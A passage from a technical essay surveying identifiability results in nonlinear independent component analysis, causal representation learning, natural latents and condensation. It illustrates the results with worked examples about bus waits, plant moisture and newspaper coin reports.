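The reason is easiest to see by comparing densities. Two models that fit the data must give each observation x the same density under each value of u. Converting a density over latents into a density over observations introduces a factor that depends on the unknown mixing function, but this factor is the same for every u, so it cancels when we take a ratio. For the buses,

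log p(x | weekend) − log p(x | weekday) = (z1 + z2)/2 − 2 ln 2.

Any rival model must reproduce this function of x, so its latents must preserve the total. This comparison alone lets them divide up the rest of the information freely. Comparing days with roadworks to ordinary weekdays in the same way gives z2/2 − ln 2, so the latents must also preserve the second wait. Together, the two functions determine both waits.

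*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these log ratios underlie many separate identifiability theorems, including those for auxiliary variables. It also shows that when u varies too little to separate the latents in an exponential-family model like the one below, the combinations of latents that appear in the ratios are still identified up to an affine map, though other combinations may not be. With only weekdays and weekends, the traveller can identify the total but not the separate waits.

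### How many values of u are enough?

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, turn this argument into a condition that we can count. They assume that each latent has a distribution from an exponential family:

p(zi | u) = [Qi(zi) / Zi(u)] exp[Ti1(zi) λi1(u) + … + Tik(zi) λik(u)].

The k functions Tij are called statistics, and u affects the latent only through their coefficients λij. The factor Qi doesn't depend on u, and Zi makes the density integrate to 1. For a normal latent whose mean and variance both change with u, the statistics are z and z², so k = 2. If the mean is fixed at zero and only the variance changes, z² is enough, so k = 1.

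With n latents there are nk coefficients, and the theorem requires nk + 1 values of u. We take one value as a baseline and subtract its coefficients from those of each other value. The resulting nk difference vectors must form an invertible matrix. Each log ratio is then a known combination of the statistics plus a constant. Because there are as many independent ratios as statistics, we can solve for the true statistics in terms of the rival model's, so the two sets differ only by an affine map. The theorem also requires the mixing function to be one-to-one, and it allows added noise of most ordinary kinds.

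The bus example has two latents with one statistic each, the wait itself, so the theorem requires three values of u. The coefficients are minus one over the mean waits: (−1, −1) on weekdays, (−½, −½) at weekends and (−1, −½) during roadworks. The differences from weekdays are (½, ½) and (0, ½), which form an invertible matrix. This identifies the waits up to an affine map. Because exponential variables aren't normal, linear independent component analysis of the weekday data alone can then separate the waits. The school example has only two values of u, one fewer than the theorem requires. Adding a third school with variances 4 and 1 would meet the requirement.

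An affine map can still mix the latents, so Khemakhem and colleagues give further conditions that reduce it to a permutation. With two or more statistics per latent, some smoothness is enough. With one statistic, it must not be monotonic, so it can be z² but not z. They also prove that normal latents can't be separated if only their means change. Suppose the abilities have a variance of 1 in every school, but their averages differ between schools. Any rotation of the abilities gives another independent pair with a variance of 1 and rotated averages, so even data from more schools can't separate the original abilities.

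| How the n latents vary with u | Values of u required | What can be recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, only the means change | n + 1 | The latents up to an affine map, and no more however many values there are |
| Normal with mean zero, only the variances change | n + 1 | Each latent separately |
| Normal, means and variances both change | 2n + 1 | Each latent separately |
| No fixed family, but with sufficiently complex changes | 2n + 1 | Each latent separately |

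The last row comes from Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, whose proof appears below. Latents whose distribution never changes can't be separated this way. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) shows that a learner can recover the latents that do change, first as a block and then individually as more distributions arrive.

The number of values of u required grows with the number of latents. A thousand normal latents with changing means and variances would need 2,001. Some models need far fewer. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) considers environments created by unknown interventions, each of which may affect several latents, and proves that on the order of log n environments are enough to recover n latents up to permutation and scaling.

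### Learning by spotting false pairs

*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) gives a method for finding the latents. It cuts a time series into segments and trains a neural network to predict which segment each data point came from, so the network has to learn how the distributions differ between segments. If each latent has one statistic that changes between segments, the outputs of the network's last hidden layer equal those statistics up to an affine map, and linear independent component analysis can separate them. For normal latents with changing variances, this recovers z² for each latent z, but not the sign of z. Hyvärinen and Morioka show that the sign is recoverable in principle, because the points where the latent is zero divide the observations into two halves, but they expect this step to be difficult in practice.

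Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner generalise the method to other auxiliary variables. The learner first collects true pairs (x, u), such as a sensor reading and the minute in which someone took it. Shuffling the values of u then produces false pairs, in which a reading has the wrong minute. Next, the learner trains a classifier to tell true pairs from false ones, using a score of the form

r(x, u) = ψ1(h1(x), u) + … + ψn(hn(x), u).

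Each feature hi may interact with u, but the features can't interact with one another. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the best score is

r(x, u) = log p(x | u) − log p(x) = q1(z1, u) + … + qn(zn, u) − log p(z).

The factor for the mixing function has cancelled again. Now treat the true latents as functions of the features and differentiate with respect to two different features, hj and hk. The classifier's score is a sum of terms that each contain one feature, so its cross-derivative is zero. The other expression for the score must also have a cross-derivative of zero, which gives

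Σi [qi″(zi, u) (∂zi/∂hj)(∂zi/∂hk) + qi′(zi, u) ∂²zi/∂hj∂hk] = c,

where primes denote derivatives with respect to zi and c doesn't depend on u. Subtracting the equation for one value of u from the equations for 2n others removes c. This leaves 2n linear equations in 2n unknowns, the products and second derivatives of the true latents. If u changes the distributions in sufficiently different ways, the equations are independent and every unknown must be zero. In particular, (∂zi/∂hj)(∂zi/∂hk) = 0 for every pair of features, so no true latent can vary with two of them. Each feature is therefore one latent on its own scale.

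The proof requires that the features, taken together, are an invertible function of x. It also requires each latent's distribution to change with the auxiliary variable in more complex ways than a single statistic can describe. For the single-statistic case, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner prove only the weaker result, which leaves an affine map that must be removed with linear independent component analysis.

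Khemakhem and colleagues instead fit the whole generative model with what they call an identifiable variational autoencoder, in which the distribution of latents depends on u. In simulations with five latents, 40 time segments and 1,000 points per segment, the recovered latents had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three kinds of autoencoder that ignored u failed. They also found that time-contrastive learning failed in a case where the mean of one observable changed strongly between segments. The classifier could identify the segment from that observable alone, without separating the latents. The identifiable autoencoder has to model all the observables and didn't have this problem.

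Khemakhem and colleagues also claimed a theorem for discrete observations in the published version of their paper, but they later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. Their simulations still suggest that recovery is possible with discrete observations. We can separate the bent coins because we can list every way of dividing four outcomes into two variables, not because this theorem covers them.

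### Where mediation and redundancy fit

Independence given u resembles mediation, but it holds between the latents. The observables usually remain dependent given u. On weekdays, for example, the traveller's total wait and second wait have a correlation of 0.71, because the second wait is part of the total.

The auxiliary variable u need not determine any latent either. Knowing that it is a weekday leaves both waits uncertain. We also can't generally compute a suitable u from x. If u were the total wait, the first wait would equal u minus the second, so the two would no longer be independent given u. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner conclude that u must contain information that x lacks.

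We could instead treat x and u as the two observables and ask whether z is a natural latent over them. When the mixing has no noise, z determines x, so z is a mediator. But u doesn't determine z, so z isn't a redund. Any pair of waits is possible on any kind of day, which means the only redund is a constant. The uniqueness theorem for natural latents therefore guarantees nothing about the waits, even though three kinds of day are enough to identify them. The auxiliary-variable theorems identify the waits by assuming that the true latents are independent given u and that any rival model has the same form.

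The two kinds of theorem can also be combined. In the coin example, redundancy between the newspapers ensures that Alice and Bob share the pair of results, and the change on Sundays separates the pair into two coins. But this separation is based on independence, and the independent variables may not be the ones a person cares about. If someone cares about whether the coins match, that concept appears only as a function of both recovered variables.

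### How much data does this take?

The theorems so far assume unlimited data. Lyu and Fu proved the first version of the contrastive result for a finite number of samples (*On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, 2022). They bound the average squared size of the cross-derivatives ∂²zi/∂hj∂hk, which would be zero if each feature matched one latent. These cross-derivatives are also zero for a linear rotation, so the bound can't rule out every kind of mixing. The linear equations in their proof also contain products of first derivatives, which can detect the mixing that the cross-derivatives miss.

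For a fixed network, the bound falls roughly as N^(−1/4) until the main source of error is the network's inability to represent the ideal score. Halving the bound therefore takes about 16 times as much data. The bound is weaker when different values of u have similar effects, and it grows exponentially with the largest score the network can produce. It is more useful for estimating how error scales with N than for deciding how many samples to collect.

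A larger network can represent the ideal score better but needs more data to train. Lyu and Fu tested this trade-off with two latents, five time segments and either 5,000 or 10,000 samples. Recovery improved as they widened the network's layers from 4 to 64 units, then declined at larger widths.

Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proposes a more explicit answer, that the required number of samples is proportional to

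(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ).

Here ε is one minus the average correlation between true and recovered latents, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and Δ is the smallest KL divergence between the latents' distributions under any two values of u. I would not rely on this formula, because normal latents with large shifts in their means have a large Δ, yet no amount of data can separate them if only their means change.

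Jiang's simulations don't support the predicted dependence on ε either. Increasing the data from 500 to 10,000 samples should have reduced the error by 78%, but the best of 15 training configurations reduced it by less than 1%. The reported errors are also inconsistent. For ten latents with Δ = 1, 5,000 samples were enough for an error of 0.10 in one experiment, but the errors were between 0.53 and 0.65 in another with the same settings.

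## What do interventions identify?

The theorems on auxiliary variables apply to latents that are independent once u is known. Many latents aren't, because they influence one another, as when the water a plant pot receives affects how moist its soil is. Researchers in causal representation learning model these influences as a graph without cycles, with an arrow from each latent to every latent it directly affects. A latent's direct causes are its parents, and its mechanism is the rule that sets its value from its parents and some independent noise. The learner sees only the observables X = f(Z) and must recover both the latents and the graph.

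Data from a single setting can't determine the latents or the arrows between them. Let w be the water a pot receives and m the moisture of its soil, each measured as a deviation from its average. Suppose m = w + e, where w and e are independent standard normal variables, and two instruments each record a different weighted sum of w and m. A rival model could use w and e as its latents, with no arrow between them, and add them in its mixing function to get m. It would fit the readings equally well. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) points out that every causal model has a rival like this, whose latents are the noise terms.

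Interventions can rule out such rivals. A soft intervention changes how a latent depends on its parents, as when a gardener adds a gel that halves the soil's response to water. A perfect intervention removes that dependence but lets the latent vary, as when the gardener replaces the soil with soil of random moisture. A do-intervention sets the latent to a fixed value. Each kind can target one latent or several at once. The data from one set of conditions form an environment, and the mixing function is the same in every environment.

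### How a local change reveals a direction

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where the mechanisms and the mixing are linear. It proves that observational data plus one perfect intervention on each latent are enough to recover the graph and the latents, up to order and scale. The learner doesn't need to know how many latents there are or which one each intervention targets.

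Their proof compares the inverse covariance matrices of different environments. For normal variables, this amounts to taking a log ratio of densities, as in the previous section. If the gardener varies the water more, so that w has a variance of 4, then

log p(x | varied water) − log p(x | usual) = 3w²/8 − ln 2.

The mechanism for m hasn't changed, so its terms cancel and only one squared term remains. Since w is a weighted sum of the readings, this determines it up to scale. If the gardener instead replaces the soil, and the new soil's moisture has a variance of 1, then

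log p(x | new soil) − log p(x | usual) = (m − w)²/2 − m²/2.

This expression contains two different weighted sums of the readings, m − w and m, and no single square can reproduce it. Squires and colleagues prove that the difference between the matrices has rank 1 if the target has no parents and rank 2 if it has some. The second intervention must therefore have targeted a latent with a parent, and that parent can only be w. We can find m itself because moisture is independent of water in the new soil, so only multiples of m are uncorrelated with w there.

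One intervention per latent is also necessary in the worst case. If the gardener only varies the water, w and e are independent in both environments, so the rival model without an arrow still fits. If the gardener only replaces the soil, the two squares reveal the arrow, but preliminary computations by Squires and colleagues suggest that the other parameters remain undetermined.

Soft interventions reveal less. With the gel, m = w/2 + e, and the log ratio still shows that water comes first. But a model that uses m + w in place of m fits equally well. In that model, the gel changes m + w from 2w + e to 1.5w + e, which is also a soft intervention. In general, soft interventions on every latent determine only which latents are ancestors of which. For example, if moisture affects a plant's growth, they can't show whether water also affects growth directly. This result doesn't cover interventions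 that change only the noise. If e becomes more variable, the log ratio has a single squared term, in m − w, and the rival model with latents w and e fits again.

These results require at least as many observables as latents. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that with fewer observables, one perfect intervention per latent is still enough if the noise isn't normal, but the learner must use more than covariances.

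Squires and colleagues ran simulations with 5 latents and 10 observables, and their estimates improved steadily as the sample size rose from 2,500 to 250,000. They also recovered a model whose parameters came from a data set of 90,000 lung cancer cells with different mutations. But in that test they simulated between 1 million and 100 million cells, at least ten times as many as in the real data set.

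### Nonlinear mixing and unrestricted mechanisms

The mixing function contributes the same factor to the density in every environment, so it cancels in the log ratios above even when the mixing is nonlinear. In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) use this to extend both results to any differentiable, one-to-one mixing function, provided that the latents still follow a linear model with normal noise. They first show that the log ratios determine the latents up to a linear map, then apply the linear argument. They defend the restriction on the latents by noting that the model can still fit complex data. The restriction can also be tested with several environments, though not with one, because it requires every log ratio to be a quadratic function of the same latents.

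Von Kügelgen and colleagues remove the restriction on the mechanisms as well, but need more data. Their result holds for any number of latents, but it requires two different perfect interventions on each one, and the learner must know which environments form a pair. Suppose the gardener replaces the soil in two environments, so that moisture m has mean 0 in the first, mean 1 in the second, and variance 1 in both. When we divide the second environment's density by the first's, all the other mechanisms cancel. The log ratio is m − ½, which depends only on m. In any rival model, the same ratio must depend on only one rival latent, so that latent is a function of m. The theorem gives component-wise recovery and the correct graph. They also prove that no interventional data of this kind could reduce the ambiguity further.

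With only two latents, ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each are enough if a further condition holds. Without pairs, a rival model might swap the targets, attributing the intervention on the soil to the water and vice versa. In such a model, the density ratio between the new-soil environment and ordinary conditions would depend on a latent that the other intervention does not affect, so the ratio would have the same distribution whether or not the gardener varied the water. The further condition is that varying the water does change this distribution. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that it could stay the same only if the mechanisms happened to be finely tuned to one another. They fitted models to 50 simulated processes with two latents. In most cases, the model with the correct graph and targets fitted new data best, and only that model recovered the latents.

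Since each latent's scale remains arbitrary, the recovered model can't predict the exact outcome of an intervention. But some causal quantities don't depend on scale. One is the strength of an arrow, defined as the KL divergence between the latents' distribution and the distribution we would get if we fed the affected latent an independent copy of its cause. For water and moisture, this strength is 0.5 bits.

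Knowing the pairs is a strong assumption. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that knowing which single-latent interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, up to the latents' names. Jiang and Aragam (2023) assume neither this knowledge nor a parametric form in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, and they need at most one intervention per latent. Their main result is about recovering the graph in models where the observables act as measurements of the latents.

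### The same pot before and after

Another approach is to measure the same pot before and after a random intervention. All the noise terms except the target's keep their values, so replacing the soil changes m but not w, while changing the water changes both. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) prove that such pairs of measurements determine the graph and each latent component-wise, even if no one records which intervention took place. The interventions must be perfect, and each latent must have some chance of being the sole target.

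After the gardener replaces the soil, the new moisture is independent of everything in the first measurement. A latent such as m + w would not be independent, because it carries over the old value of w. The proof relies on the fact that x and 1 − x are the only smooth functions that keep a uniform variable between 0 and 1 uniform, which rules out any other latent. It wouldn't work for latents with two or more dimensions, because they can also be rotated.

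Brehmer and colleagues say that requiring perfect interventions is arguably the biggest mismatch between their assumptions and many real systems. The gel illustrates their counterexample for imperfect interventions, in which the rival latent is m + w. Pairs are also harder to obtain than separate environments. For example, a biologist who has to destroy a cell to measure it can't measure it again after an intervention.

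### Fewer environments and less tidy interventions

Intervening on one latent at a time would require n interventions for n latents, but *Beyond identifiability* reduces this to the order of log n by fixing several latents at once. Suppose there are six latents and four environments, and each latent is fixed in a different pair of environments and varies in the other two. Three latents vary in each environment, but only one varies in both environments of any given pair. With linear mixing, the observables in each environment vary only in the directions of the latents that vary there, so the one direction the pair shares belongs to that latent. With this scheme, 13 environments plus one without interventions are enough for 1,000 latents.

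The theorem and the method both require that for any two latents, some environment fixes the first but not the second, and another does the reverse. The data must also cover two noise levels, with the noise variance changing by a different ratio for each latent. Lee, Jin and Aragam also prove finite-sample guarantees for recovering the graph, the mixing matrix and the intervention targets. Earlier guarantees of this kind applied to single-latent interventions, which need at least as many environments as latents. The new guarantees are still limited to linear models.

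Ng and colleagues allow nonlinear mixing and soft or perfect interventions on any number of unknown latents, but assume that each latent is a nonlinear function of its parents plus normal noise. If moisture is m = g(w) + e, where w is water and e is the noise, the curvature of the log density in m is the same everywhere, while its curvature in w varies. This difference distinguishes latents with no children from the others, and working backwards from them gives the full graph. The latents are only partly identified, because each may be recovered mixed with any parent that directly affects all of its children. Moisture has no children in the example, so it may be recovered mixed with water. If moisture affected growth, and water affected growth only through moisture, then moisture would be recovered unmixed. The theorem also requires many environments, eight for just two latents joined by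 an arrow.

| Result | Assumptions about the model | Interventions | Environments for 10 latents | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear mechanisms and mixing | One perfect intervention per latent | 11 | Order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear normal latents, nonlinear mixing | One perfect intervention per latent | 11 | Order and scale |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Nonlinear mechanisms and mixing | Two perfect interventions per latent, in known pairs | 20 | Order and an invertible function of each latent |
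| Brehmer and colleagues | Nonlinear mechanisms and mixing | Random perfect interventions, with measurements before and after | One collection of pairs | Order and an invertible function of each latent |
| *Beyond identifiability* | Linear mechanisms and mixing | Do-interventions on several latents at once | 6, with two noise levels | Order and scale |
| Ng and colleagues | Nonlinear mechanisms with normal noise, nonlinear mixing | Soft or perfect, on any number of latents | Depends on the graph | Some latents may be mixed with certain parents |

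### When only groups of latents can change

In many systems, experimenters cannot change the latents one at a time or in combinations that separate them. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, use pairs of observations from before and after an intervention, but let each intervention target a group of latents. These data often identify only a coarser causal model, or abstraction, in which one variable may stand for several latents. They call a model identifiable up to an abstraction if every model that fits the data is a more detailed version of that abstraction. They use the graph and the groups that interventions can target to calculate how coarse the abstraction must be.

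For example, suppose every intervention that targets a or b targets both, and only a affects a third latent, c. If a and b are independent standard normal variables before and after the intervention, we can apply the radius-dependent rotation from earlier without changing the data. Both rotated latents then affect c. The pair affects c in all the models, but which of its members affect c varies from model to model.

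This matters less to someone interested in a coarse concept. A heater changes the speeds of all the molecules in a gas together, and someone who cares only about temperature doesn't need to separate them. But recovering the speeds as a block guarantees only that temperature is some function of the block, and doesn't determine which function.

The change in the distribution can supply that function. At absolute temperature T, the probability density of the molecules' velocities is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is their total kinetic energy and k is Boltzmann's constant. The log ratio of the densities at two temperatures is therefore a multiple of E plus a constant. If a one-to-one function of the velocities produces the measurements, a learner can find E by comparing the measurements' distributions at the two temperatures, without identifying any individual molecule. This is an instance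 of the result by Yi and colleagues that combinations of latents can be identifiable when the separate latents aren't. The heater must change only the temperature, because stirring the gas as well would add other terms to the log ratio.

In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), observed low-level variables affect one another through hidden factors. If we knew the mechanisms, we could collapse the model to one over the factors alone, and the paper proves that the resulting model would be a valid causal abstraction. It also gives conditions under which a learner who doesn't know the mechanisms can recover the factors and their causal model, up to simple changes of variable.

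### Invariance without causes

Theorems about views and theorems about interventions both rely on something that stays the same. Two views share exact values, such as the height of a vase in two pictures of it. An intervention leaves some distributions unchanged. Replacing the soil, for example, can change the amount of water in a particular pot but not the distribution of water across pots. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024), Yao, Rancati and colleagues propose that such invariances identify the latents in both cases, and derive 30 earlier results from this principle.

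Their theorem assumes that the learner knows which data sets share an invariant property, such as a value or a distribution, and trains encoders whose outputs preserve it. The outputs recover the invariant latents as a block if they also keep all the information about those latents, and if the property fails for any encoder that responds to other latents. The second condition would fail if the new soil's moisture had the same variance as the old soil's, because the distribution of m would then be unchanged too, and this test couldn't distinguish moisture from water. The latents that vary are generally not identifiable, like style in the theorems on views.

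The invariance need not come from a real intervention. Yao and colleagues consider a chain z1 → z2 → z3 and replace z2 with a fresh draw, while z3 still responds to the old value of z2. This makes no causal sense, because the new z2 doesn't affect z3. They call it a "nintervention", and conclude from simulations that existing interventional methods need only the unchanged distributions. Recovering the arrows still requires causal assumptions.

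They also trained a classifier to detect grooming in videos of ants and used it to estimate the effect of a chemical treatment. Adding a penalty that encouraged equal errors across experiments reduced the relative bias of the estimate from 100% to 20% on average, although too strong a penalty made the classifier worse. This supports using invariance in practice, but the classifier learned from labelled videos, so the experiment didn't test whether latents can be recovered without labels.

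### A switch that affects one sensor

Natural latents need no interventions, but they can differ from the latents that interventions identify. Suppose a greenhouse has ten thermometers, nine of which read the air temperature T exactly. The tenth hangs next to a lamp on a hidden dimmer switch and reads T + D, where D is the lamp's effect. In suitable units, T and D are independent standard normal variables. If someone varies the dimmer more, raising the variance of D to 4, the variance of the tenth reading rises from 2 to 5 and the other readings are unaffected. By the theorem of Squires and colleagues, this intervention and one on the air temperature together identify D up to scale, even though D affects only one sensor.

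If we divide the thermometers into two groups of five, T is an exact natural latent, because each group determines it and the groups are independent once we know it. D isn't a redund, because the group without the tenth thermometer contains no information about D. Bob can explain all the dependence between the groups with T alone, treating the lamp as noise in one reading, so Alice can't be sure of finding D in Bob's latents.

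However, we can identify T without intervening on the greenhouse. Redundancy is enough, because no other mixture of T and D can be worked out from each group separately. Assuming only independence would not identify T from the same data, because two independent normal latents can be rotated and still be independent.

Passive observation can't establish what causes what. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) describes three graphs, X → Y → W, X ← Y → W and X ← Y ← W, that can produce the same distribution when all relationships are linear and the noise is normal. Y mediates between X and W in all three, but changing X affects W only in the first. Mediation and redundancy depend only on the joint distribution, so a natural latent might be a cause of the observables, an effect of one of them, or a step between them.

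### Natural latents over a mixture

Wentworth and Lorell's nearest analogue to several environments is a theorem in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, motivated by the question of what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. The theorem concerns several distributions over the same observables and a mixture that draws from distribution k with probability αk. The same rule determines the latent from the observables in every distribution, much as the same mixing function applies in every environment. By the theorem, if the latent is approximately natural over the mixture and remains so when the weights αk change, it is approximately natural over each distribution.

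For redundancy, the weights don't need to change. The error in the mixture is at least the weighted average of the errors in its components, so if the mixture has an error of ε, the error in component k is at most ε/αk, where αk is the component's weight. For example, if a component has a weight of 10% and the mixture's error is 0.01 bits, the component's error is at most 0.1 bits.

Mediation is harder, because mixing can hide dependence. Suppose two greenhouses each have two vents, and each vent is open half the time. In one greenhouse, the vents are always open or closed together. In the other, one is open exactly when the other is closed. In an equal mixture of data from both greenhouses, the vents are independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent. Within either greenhouse, the same constant leaves 1 bit of dependence unexplained.

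The essay gives two definitions of robustness. If the errors stay small for all weights, the conclusion follows immediately, because we can put all the weight on one component. The weaker definition requires the error to have a slope of zero with respect to the weights. If the slope only has to be zero at the current weights, the vents are a counterexample. The mediation error is at its minimum of zero when the weights are equal, so its slope is zero, yet each greenhouse has an error of 1 bit. At weights of 60% and 40%, the mediation error rises to 0.03 bits. For variables with finitely many values, the conclusion also follows if the error stays constant over a small range of weights around the current ones, because it must then be constant for all weights. Alice can't check this from the mixture alone, since the same mixed data could have come from two greenhouses whose vents are independent.

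## Can overlapping observations divide shared information into separate concepts?

The Herald and the Courier each report the tosses of two fair coins. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, Alice and Bob must both capture the pair of results, but they can divide it differently. Alice may record the two coins, while Bob records the first coin and whether the coins match. Changing the coins' distributions, as with the bent coins on Sundays, can settle which division is right. Adding newspapers that report different things also works, even if the coins are always fair.

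Suppose the Mail reports only the first coin. That coin is then all that the Mail, the Herald and the Courier have in common, so anyone who looks for the largest redund over all three will find it. Alice and Bob can still disagree about what else the Herald and the Courier share. Alice can use the second coin and Bob the match, since each carries 1 bit and is independent of the first coin. If the Star reports only the second coin, that coin is what the Herald, the Courier and the Star have in common, so Bob needs a variable for it too.

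### One encoder for each view

Yao and colleagues develop this idea for continuous latents. They define the content of each set of views as the latents that influence every view in that set. Their example has four views and six latents.

| View | Latents that influence it |
|---|---|
| 1 | z1, z2, z3, z4, z5 |
| 2 | z1, z2, z3, z5, z6 |
| 3 | z1, z2, z3, z4, z6 |
| 4 | z1, z2, z4, z5, z6 |

The content of views 1 and 2 is z1, z2, z3 and z5. The content of views 1 and 3 is z1, z2, z3 and z4, and the content of all four views is z1 and z2. A learner could recover each of these blocks by training separate encoders for each set of views. This takes 28 encoders for four views and 5,110 for ten.

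Yao and colleagues prove that one encoder per view is enough. Each encoder has as many outputs as its view has latents, and for each set of views, a list of zeros and ones selects the outputs that encode the content those views share. For example, the encoder for view 1 might use (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) for the content it shares with view 2 and (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) for the content it shares with view 3. Training aligns the selected outputs across views and, among the solutions that align them best, favours lists with more ones. The method requires the number of latents in each view, but not the number that any two views share.

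An entropy term again stops the encoders from discarding information. Applied directly to the outputs, it would favour a uniform distribution, which makes the outputs independent, but the true latents may be dependent. Yao and colleagues therefore apply the term to a further function of the outputs, so that each encoder must be invertible but its outputs can still be dependent.

### Combining the blocks

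Once a learner has recovered some blocks, it can use three rules to identify others. One is that the intersection of two blocks is always identifiable, because the learner can treat the recovered blocks as two new views whose content is the latents they have in common. For example, intersecting {z1, z2, z3, z5} with {z1, z2, z3, z4} gives {z1, z2, z3}.

The complement rule lets us remove one block of latents from another, but only if the remaining latents are independent of the removed ones. If z3 is independent of z1 and z2, we can remove {z1, z2} from {z1, z2, z3} and recover z3 alone. Without independence, we can't use the views to distinguish z3 from z3 + z1. Every view that contains z3 also contains z1, so another model can use z3 + z1 as a latent and subtract z1 in its mixing functions.

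Yao and colleagues state this rule for complements of any size, but independence is enough only if a single latent remains. Suppose two remain, s1 and s2, which are independent standard normal variables, and every view that contains them also contains a latent c that is independent of both. If we rotate the pair (s1, s2) by an angle equal to c, the rotated pair is standard normal whatever c is, so it is also independent of c. The rotation can be undone using c, so a model with the rotated pair fits just as well, even though that pair is a function of c as well as of s1 and s2. This can't happen with a single continuous latent. Apart from a fixed rescaling, the only smooth invertible change that keeps its distribution the same for every c is a reversal, and the model can't switch between reversing and not reversing as c varies smoothly. This argument doesn't apply to coins, so Bob's match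 can be the second coin with heads and tails swapped whenever the first coin lands tails.

The union rule merges two blocks if their common latents and the latents found in only one of them are all mutually independent. Placing the two blocks side by side gives all the information in the union but records the common latents twice. The independence condition lets the learner remove the duplicates.

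In the four-view example, these rules can isolate z3, z4, z5 and z6 if each is independent of z1 and z2. They can never separate z1 from z2, because every view contains both, so every block the rules produce contains both or neither. Any smooth, invertible transformation of z1 and z2 together gives another model that fits all four views. A fifth view containing z1 and z3 but not z2 would isolate z1, because its intersection with {z1, z2} is z1 alone.

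Yao and colleagues simulated the four-view example with independent latents and found that each learned block predicted its own latents almost perfectly and the others hardly at all. They also trained encoders on two pictures and a caption, supplying the correct selections instead of learning them. A single run reproduced von Kügelgen and colleagues' earlier results for pairs of pictures and Daunhawer and colleagues' earlier results for pictures with captions.

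Separating individual latents in images was harder. On a disentanglement score where 1 is perfect, Yao and colleagues' method scored 0.42 on one set of images and 0.30 on another, while Locatello and colleagues' method for pairs of images scored 0.11 and 0.09. Theorems cover both methods, so the low scores must come from imperfect training, limited data or images that don't meet the assumptions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover finite samples or discrete variables such as the coins.

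### Filing information by what it is about

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation applies to discrete variables and doesn't assume a true process. Abram Demski's essay *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the analogy of an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If two answers rely on the same information, it should go in a single notebook with both tags, because otherwise the clerk would fetch two copies of it when a visitor asks both questions.

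This differs from compression, which minimises the length of the whole record. Harwood (2026) explains in *Condensation: Motivation and Definitions* that the joint entropy of a set of variables is a lower bound on the average length of a code for all of them. But a reader may have to decode all of a short code to learn one fact. *Condensation and Relevance* describes the alternative as local relevance, where a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question.

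In the probabilistic version, each latent Λ_A has an index A, the set of observables to which it contributes. The latents whose indices include an observable must together determine it. A latent Λ_B is above Λ_A if B contains everything in A and more. The conditioned score of a question about a set of observables Q is

score(Q) = Σ H(Λ_A | all latents above Λ_A),

where the sum covers every A that overlaps Q. Anyone who fetches a latent also fetches all the latents above it, so the score counts only what the latent adds to them. It can't be less than H(X_Q), the entropy of the observables in question. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every Q.

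The table applies the score to the Herald, the Courier and the Mail, with all costs in bits.

| Filing | Question about the Herald | About the Mail | About the Herald and Courier | About the Herald and Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each paper's contents separately | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Both coins under all three papers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First coin under all three, second coin under the Herald and Courier | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
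| First coin under all three, match under the Herald and Courier | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Alice's filing and Bob's are both perfect, so the score can't choose between the second coin and the match.

We can split any excess cost into two errors:

score(Q) − H(X_Q) = D + H(Λ_Q | X_Q),

where Λ_Q stands for all the latents fetched. D is the KL divergence between the latents' true distribution and one in which each latent depends directly only on those above it. This is how Wentworth and Lorell measure mediation errors, by comparing a distribution with its factorisation along a graph. The other term is the uncertainty about the latents that remains once we know the answer, like a redundancy error. Both are zero for every question in a perfect condensation. In particular, each observable must then determine every latent that contributes to it.

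### What two condensations share

Two perfect condensations of the same observables, Alice's and Bob's, agree on each latent taken together with all the latents above it. For two observables, this follows from the theorem that a mediator determines every redund. Alice's latents that contribute to both X1 and X2 are functions of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, so together they are a redund. X1 and X2 are independent given Bob's latents that contribute to both, so together those latents are a mediator. Bob's shared latents therefore determine Alice's, and swapping the roles shows that hers determine his. Repeating the argument extends the result to larger sets of observables.

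Alice and Bob must therefore agree on the first coin, because nothing is above it. Below it, they agree only on the pair of coins, so Bob can keep using whether the coins match in place of the second coin. Adding more papers won't change this if every paper that reports the second coin also reports the first.

These bundles are the same blocks that Yao and colleagues identify, because the latents that influence both view 1 and view 2 are, by definition, exactly those whose indices include both views. The complement rule goes further than condensation by using smoothness and independence to separate a single latent from those above it.

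### From natural latents to condensations and back

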